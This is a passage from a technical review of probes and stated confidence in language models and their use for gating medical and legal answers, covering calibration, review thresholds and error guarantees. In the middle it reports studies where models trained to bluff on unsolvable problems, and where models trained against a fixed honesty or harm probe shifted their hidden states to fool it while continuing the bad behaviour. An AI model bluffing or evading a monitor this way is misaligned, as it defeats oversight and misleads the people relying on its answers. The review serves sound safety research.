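Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the targets to the right questions. This second experiment was unplanned, used one model and one training run, and needs replication.

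Even the rescued model was badly calibrated. It gave a confidence of 5% for about half the questions and 95% for nearly all the rest, but was right on 22% of the first group and 77% of the second. Those figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. Recalibration could correct the two values, but the model would still have only two levels of confidence.

Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. Imitating wrong answers probably doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy fell just as much when the training set contained only correct answers. Wang and colleagues also train models to state confidence. They use all responses to teach the confidence but only correct ones to teach the answer. That precaution might not have prevented the drop in Gemma's accuracy.

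Cacioli's follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), uses probe readings as training targets. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers. Results were weaker at 70 billion, where a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, as measured from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, which users do not see. After Platt scaling, the ECE was 0.042 in one reported test.

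### Loss of an independent check

Before such training, a probe and a model's stated confidence are separate signals. If the model states 95% and the probe gives 0.4, the disagreement is a warning. Training is designed to make the two agree, so it removes much of that warning. Across TriviaQA questions, the trained Qwen's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.91 with the original probe's readings. A doctor who saw both numbers would learn little more than from one, and both would often be wrong on the same questions.

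The probe may also become less accurate because fine-tuning changes the hidden states it reads. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that confidence training reorganized the hidden state at the token where the model states its confidence. A probe at that token might start to detect the number the model is about to state instead of the chance that its answer is right.

Xi and colleagues applied their original probe only to the original model's answers, so their results don't show whether the probe still works on the trained model. No one appears to have published a test of this for a confidence probe.

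Evidence from other kinds of probe is mixed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through training on a coding task that did not involve the probe. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Much of the fixed probe's decline occurred because it no longer matched the model.

In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), training taught models to bluff on problems whose answers they could not derive. A fixed probe still separated these problems from solvable ones, with an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.99. But in ten of the runs, its average score for the unsolvable problems had moved to the "solvable" side of the original cut-off. A confidence probe whose scores shifted in the same way would still rank answers well but give probabilities that were much too high.

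The danger is greater when training directly rewards a model for changing the probe's reading. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried this with probes for harmful and dishonest responses. When the probe was fixed, the models' hidden states soon shifted to the side it classified as acceptable, while the bad behaviour continued. Updating the probe throughout training largely prevented this, and a newly fitted probe could still detect harmful or dishonest responses afterwards. Xi and colleagues' method creates less pressure of this kind because they trained on edited text and never rewarded the new model for its own probe readings.

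One way to keep a probe from going out of date is to leave the model it reads unchanged. *Features as Rewards* (2026) rewards a model using readings from its original version, and *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) likewise calculates its confidence targets without the newly trained weights. A provider could keep the original model and have it read the new model's answers. The probe's input would then differ only because the answers differ, but the probe would still not be independent of a stated confidence that copies it.

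### More trust in the remaining errors

Xi and colleagues warn that people may trust a model more if its stated confidence is well calibrated. Its remaining errors could then do more harm than the same errors from a visibly overconfident model.

Suppose a hospital tests the trained Qwen on questions like those in TriviaQA and finds an average calibration error of 2 percentage points. Staff would have good reason to rely on its confidence numbers. If patients then asked questions as unfamiliar as those in the other sets, the error would be about 11 points, and staff could not tell from the text that calibration had worsened. The original model's error on those questions was far larger, but staff who had seen it assign high confidence to many wrong answers might already have learned to ignore the number. Xi and colleagues did not test how people use the confidence statements, so the size of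 this effect is unknown.

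## Using a probe as a check on advice

A provider can also leave the model's stated confidence alone and use a probe to decide which answers to send out. How well this works at a hospital or law firm depends on how often the model is wrong there and how many locally graded answers are available for setting a threshold. With 1,000 locally graded answers to questions about medical scans, researchers could release more than half of the answers from the three best models while guaranteeing an error rate below 20%. They could not guarantee 5% with any number of graded answers they tried.

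### From a reading to a decision

Suppose a client asks how long she has to appeal, and the model answers 28 days with a stated confidence of 95%. The provider runs the probe on the finished answer and uses the reading to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. If that chance is low, the client gets the answer. If it is high despite the stated 95%, a lawyer reviews the answer first. For readings in between, the service could soften the answer, for example by telling her to confirm the deadline with the court. Such a warning suits mistakes the client can easily check, but it doesn't correct the deadline.

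*Detection Without Correction* (2026) argues that a probe's only unique advantage is that it can be used before the model answers, so a medical, legal or financial service could refer the question without producing an answer. In its tests, output confidence detected errors at least as well as the probe in every model above 410 million parameters, so the paper recommends combining the two.

The threshold should depend on what errors cost. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gives a rule that amounts to this:

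release the answer if chance of error < cost of a review / cost of a released error

If a lawyer's review costs $50 and a released error costs $1,000 on average, the service should release an answer without review only if its chance of being wrong is less than 5%. This assumes that the reviewer corrects every error and that answers the probe rates as 5% likely to be wrong are wrong 5% of the time.

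### When the error rate changes

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at one hospital and 200 of them are wrong. A threshold on the probe's reading flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A second hospital uses the same model, probe and threshold, but its questions are easier and only 100 answers are wrong.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 |
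| Right answers flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Share of released answers that are wrong | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 850 (4.7%) |

At the first hospital, clinicians review 200 answers, including 120 wrong ones that would otherwise go straight to patients. If they miss a quarter of these errors, 30 wrong answers still reach patients.

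A flag means less at the second hospital, although the probe separates right from wrong answers equally well at both. The AUROC is the same because it doesn't depend on how many answers of each kind there are. The chance that a flagged answer is wrong does depend on it:

odds of error after a flag = odds before × (share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged)

At the first hospital, this gives odds of (200/800) × (0.6/0.1) = 1.5, or a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 60%. At the second, it gives odds of (100/900) × 6 ≈ 0.67, or a probability of 40%.

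A probe calibrated at the first hospital would still give flagged answers a 60% chance of error at the second. The second hospital can correct this by multiplying the probe's odds by the ratio of the two sites' error odds, here (1/9)/(1/4) = 4/9. For a linear probe that predicts errors, this means adding ln(4/9), about −0.81, to the constant b. The hospital needs only enough marked answers to estimate its own error rate. But the correction works only if the probe still flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and a different kind of question could change both rates.

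A rise in the error rate is more dangerous. At a third hospital with 350 wrong answers, the same threshold would release 725 answers, and 140 of them (19%) would be wrong.

Assuming the wrong starting rate can also badly miscalibrate a forecast. Saka had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score each paragraph of facts in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, then combined the scores with an odds formula. The formula treated 89.8%, the share of violations in the training cases, as the neutral score, so a paragraph scored at 70% counted as evidence against a violation. These errors multiplied over a long case. With this formula and a second method of combining evidence, Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.158 to 0.457.

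### Automating the answers above a threshold

In gated automation, a system acts without review on answers whose confidence score is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested gated automation on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. Their linear probe reads the final layer at the last token of the answer. They trained it on 74,873 marked answers and tested it on 10,705, of which the model got 81% right. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a given passage.

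For closed models, the researchers trained text classifiers on the passage, question and answer, using the same labels. They then found the threshold at which the released answers reached each accuracy target. The last column covers six datasets not used in training, including one of biomedical questions.

| Signal | AUROC | Released at 90% accuracy | Released at 95% | Released at 97% | Released at 95%, new datasets |
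|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Average token probability | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a 95% accuracy target, the probe would release 621 of 1,000 answers, about 31 of them wrong. Reviewers would get the other 379, of which 43% would be wrong. The probe's lead over the text classifier is much larger at this target than in AUROC because results at a strict target depend only on the answers with the highest scores.

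Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.07 against 0.22, but it took only eight different values and hardly separated right from wrong answers. Platt scaling cut the probe's ECE to 0.006.

The model's accuracy fell to 65% on the new datasets. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%. Alves and Vermeersch did not separate the effect of the higher error rate from other changes, but it can be estimated from their figures. On the original questions, the probe released 76% of the right answers and, by implication, about 17% of the wrong ones. At those rates, about 89% of the answers released on the new datasets would have been right, so the higher error rate explains most of the drop. The probe's scores had also shifted, since it released only 63% of the right answers on the new datasets.

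Finding an answer in a passage is very different from giving medical or legal advice. On 164 TruthfulQA questions, where the model had no passage to consult, the probe's AUROC was only 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the model's judgement of its own answers. That sample is too small to rank the two, but it provides no evidence that the probe's advantage extends to questions the model answers from memory.

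The thresholds also don't guarantee the accuracy they were chosen for. One text classifier's threshold, chosen for 97% accuracy, gave 94.2% on fresh answers, so the error rate was almost twice the intended 3%.

### Guarantees from local labels

A threshold can look good on a sample by luck. Suppose a hospital wants at most 10% of its released answers to be wrong. It grades 100 answers that scored above a threshold and finds five errors. If the true error rate were 10%, five or fewer errors would occur about 5.8% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the hospital can't rule that rate out. Ten errors in 200 answers is the same observed rate, but a true rate of 10% would produce ten or fewer errors only 0.8% of the time.

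The more thresholds a hospital tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. Learn-then-Test corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass among the thresholds. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 thresholds, so each has to pass at 0.25%. Ten errors in 200 would then fail, while 15 in 300 would pass because the chance of getting that result by luck is 0.13%. The hospital uses whichever passing threshold releases the most answers. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) applies the method with 1,250 labelled clinical decisions and escalates a whole class of decisions if no threshold passes.

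The hospital can then state with 95% confidence that the average error rate among released answers is below the limit. This holds for any score, because a poor probe only reduces the number of answers the hospital can release. But future questions have to come from the same source as the labelled ones. The counts above also include only answers over the threshold, so a hospital that releases half its answers needs twice as many labels. Strict limits require many labels. To guarantee a 5% limit at a single threshold, the hospital needs at least 59 labelled answers over it, even if none are wrong.

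A limit below the model's error rate also forces the hospital to withhold a minimum share of answers, however good the probe is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum for answers that are either right or wrong:

share withheld ≥ (error rate − limit) / (1 − limit)

To reduce the error rate from 20% to the 10% limit, a perfect probe would withhold 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, of the answers. That is 111 of 1,000, all of them wrong. The threshold at the first hospital withheld 200 to reach the same 10%.

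### Medical image questions

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) measured how many labels such guarantees require. They used five open models that can read images, none specialized in medicine, and nine confidence scores. Two scores came from token probabilities, three from extra prompts and four from probes trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. A language model graded the answers.

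A site without labels has to pick a fixed cut-off and can't check what error rate it will give. With a cut-off of 0.8, the error rate for two of the probes stayed within 20% in 16 of 28 combinations of model, probe and dataset. It exceeded 20% in the other 12, reaching 72.3% in one case.

A site with labels can use them all to set a threshold for an existing probe, or use half to train a new probe on local questions and the other half to set its threshold. The table compares these options for one type of probe, with 1,000 labels, a 20% limit and questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans.

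| Model | Accuracy | Released, existing probe | Released, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

With 500 labels, a new probe could release fewer answers than an existing one. For Qwen, the existing probe released 48.7% of answers and the new one 5.1%, because only 250 labels remained to set the new probe's threshold. On pathology images, no existing score released anything, while a new probe with 2,500 labels released up to 31% for one model.

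The statistical allowance for luck was necessary. When the researchers chose a threshold only because its error rate on the labelled questions was acceptable, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. When they used Learn-then-Test, this happened in 1 of 210 cases.

A 20% error rate is far too high for most medical advice, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues present it only as an illustration. With a 10% limit, at most 26.9% of any single model's answers were released, and with a 5% limit, none were.

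AUROC poorly predicted the share of answers each method released. On the largest dataset, a probe with an AUROC of 0.627 released 2.1% of answers across the five models, while a token-probability score with an AUROC of 0.625 released 7.1%. On the scan questions, a classifier that used only the question text had a higher AUROC than the existing probe (0.786 against 0.695), but it released 13.3% of answers, compared with 37.6% for the new probe.

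Related labels also provide less evidence than independent ones. The scan questions cover only 180 images, with nearly 12 questions per image. When the researchers counted images instead of questions, the new probe's share fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and the existing probe's fell from 6.8% to zero. Similarly, a law firm that marks ten answers about one contract has fewer than ten independent labels.

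### Patients and jurisdictions behind the average

Suppose a probe gives each of 1,000 answers a 20% chance of being wrong. Of 800 answers about adults, 120 are wrong (15%), and of 200 about children, 80 are wrong (40%). The 200 errors match the probe's 20% estimate, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though the error rate for children is twice that estimate. A legal service with most of its clients in one jurisdiction could similarly underestimate the risk for clients in other jurisdictions.

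The remedy is to check calibration and set a threshold within each group, but each group then needs its own labels. Wang and colleagues set separate thresholds in their medical system for answers that were unanimous immediately and answers that needed a search first. On MedQA, the immediately unanimous answers already had an error rate below the 15% limit, but with the labels available, the method could release only 55% of them on average.

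Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty in law. Saka also built a system, without a probe, that either predicts whether the human rights court will find a violation or refers the case to a person. With a 95% accuracy target, it decided 14% of 1,000 cases and got 96.8% of those right. But only about 100 of the cases ended without a violation. For that outcome, the error rate exceeded its limit in 46% of random splits of the data, though the intended maximum was 5% of splits. Each split left about 51 such cases for setting the threshold, too few to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% even if the system made no errors on them. Some of the failures may be noise in small test sets, but a sound procedure would have left these predictions to people.

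### Late and missing labels in law

A clinician can often grade a medical answer the same day, but a forecast about a lawsuit cannot be labeled right or wrong until the court rules, which may take years. If the parties settle, it never gets a label. By the time a court rules, the provider will probably have replaced the model, and a new model needs a new probe and a new threshold. Cases that reach judgment also differ from those that settle, so a threshold based on judged cases may not suit most clients.

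Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive is not reliable. Kotte took thresholds set on one general dataset and applied them to another, in 16 tests where the error rate on the new dataset exceeded the limit. A fixed threshold failed to keep errors within the limit in 14 of the tests, and so did thresholds adjusted after each outcome. A monitor given the outcome of every answer, including withheld ones, approved none of the 16, which was the safe result. A legal service would rarely have that much information.

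Lawyers review the answers that the service withholds, which provides labels for them, but nobody reviews the released answers unless the service arranges it. Alves and Vermeersch recommend reviewing a sample of high-confidence answers to detect such changes. In law, the sample could focus on points that an expert can settle immediately, such as whether a cited case supports an argument.

### Who can run the check

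Wang notes that an institution can run a probe only on a model it hosts itself. Customers of closed services have to rely on output signals or a text classifier. In Alves and Vermeersch's tests, these methods released almost no answers on new datasets at 95% accuracy.

A developer could run the probe and return its reading with each answer. The customer could then recalibrate the readings and set a threshold, because Learn-then-Test needs only a score and local labels. The customer would also need notice of every model update, since an update can make the old threshold invalid.

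No company appears to have reported using a probe to check the advice of a medical or legal product, though some may do so without disclosing it, and no regulator appears to require it. Medicine has few regulated products to examine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, mentions one narrow language-model function, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025 for use under a clinician's supervision.

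The closest official document is the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments and sets no requirements. According to Innolitics, it proposes ten areas for testing, including one on calibration, uncertainty and referral to clinicians, and another on performance in patient subgroups. A probe could help a product pass such tests, but the product could also pass without one.

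The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to test the finished product, not the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA to support such products. Innolitics's list of what the agency would like to see in these files includes results for subgroups and commitments to announce updates, but not access to hidden states. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.
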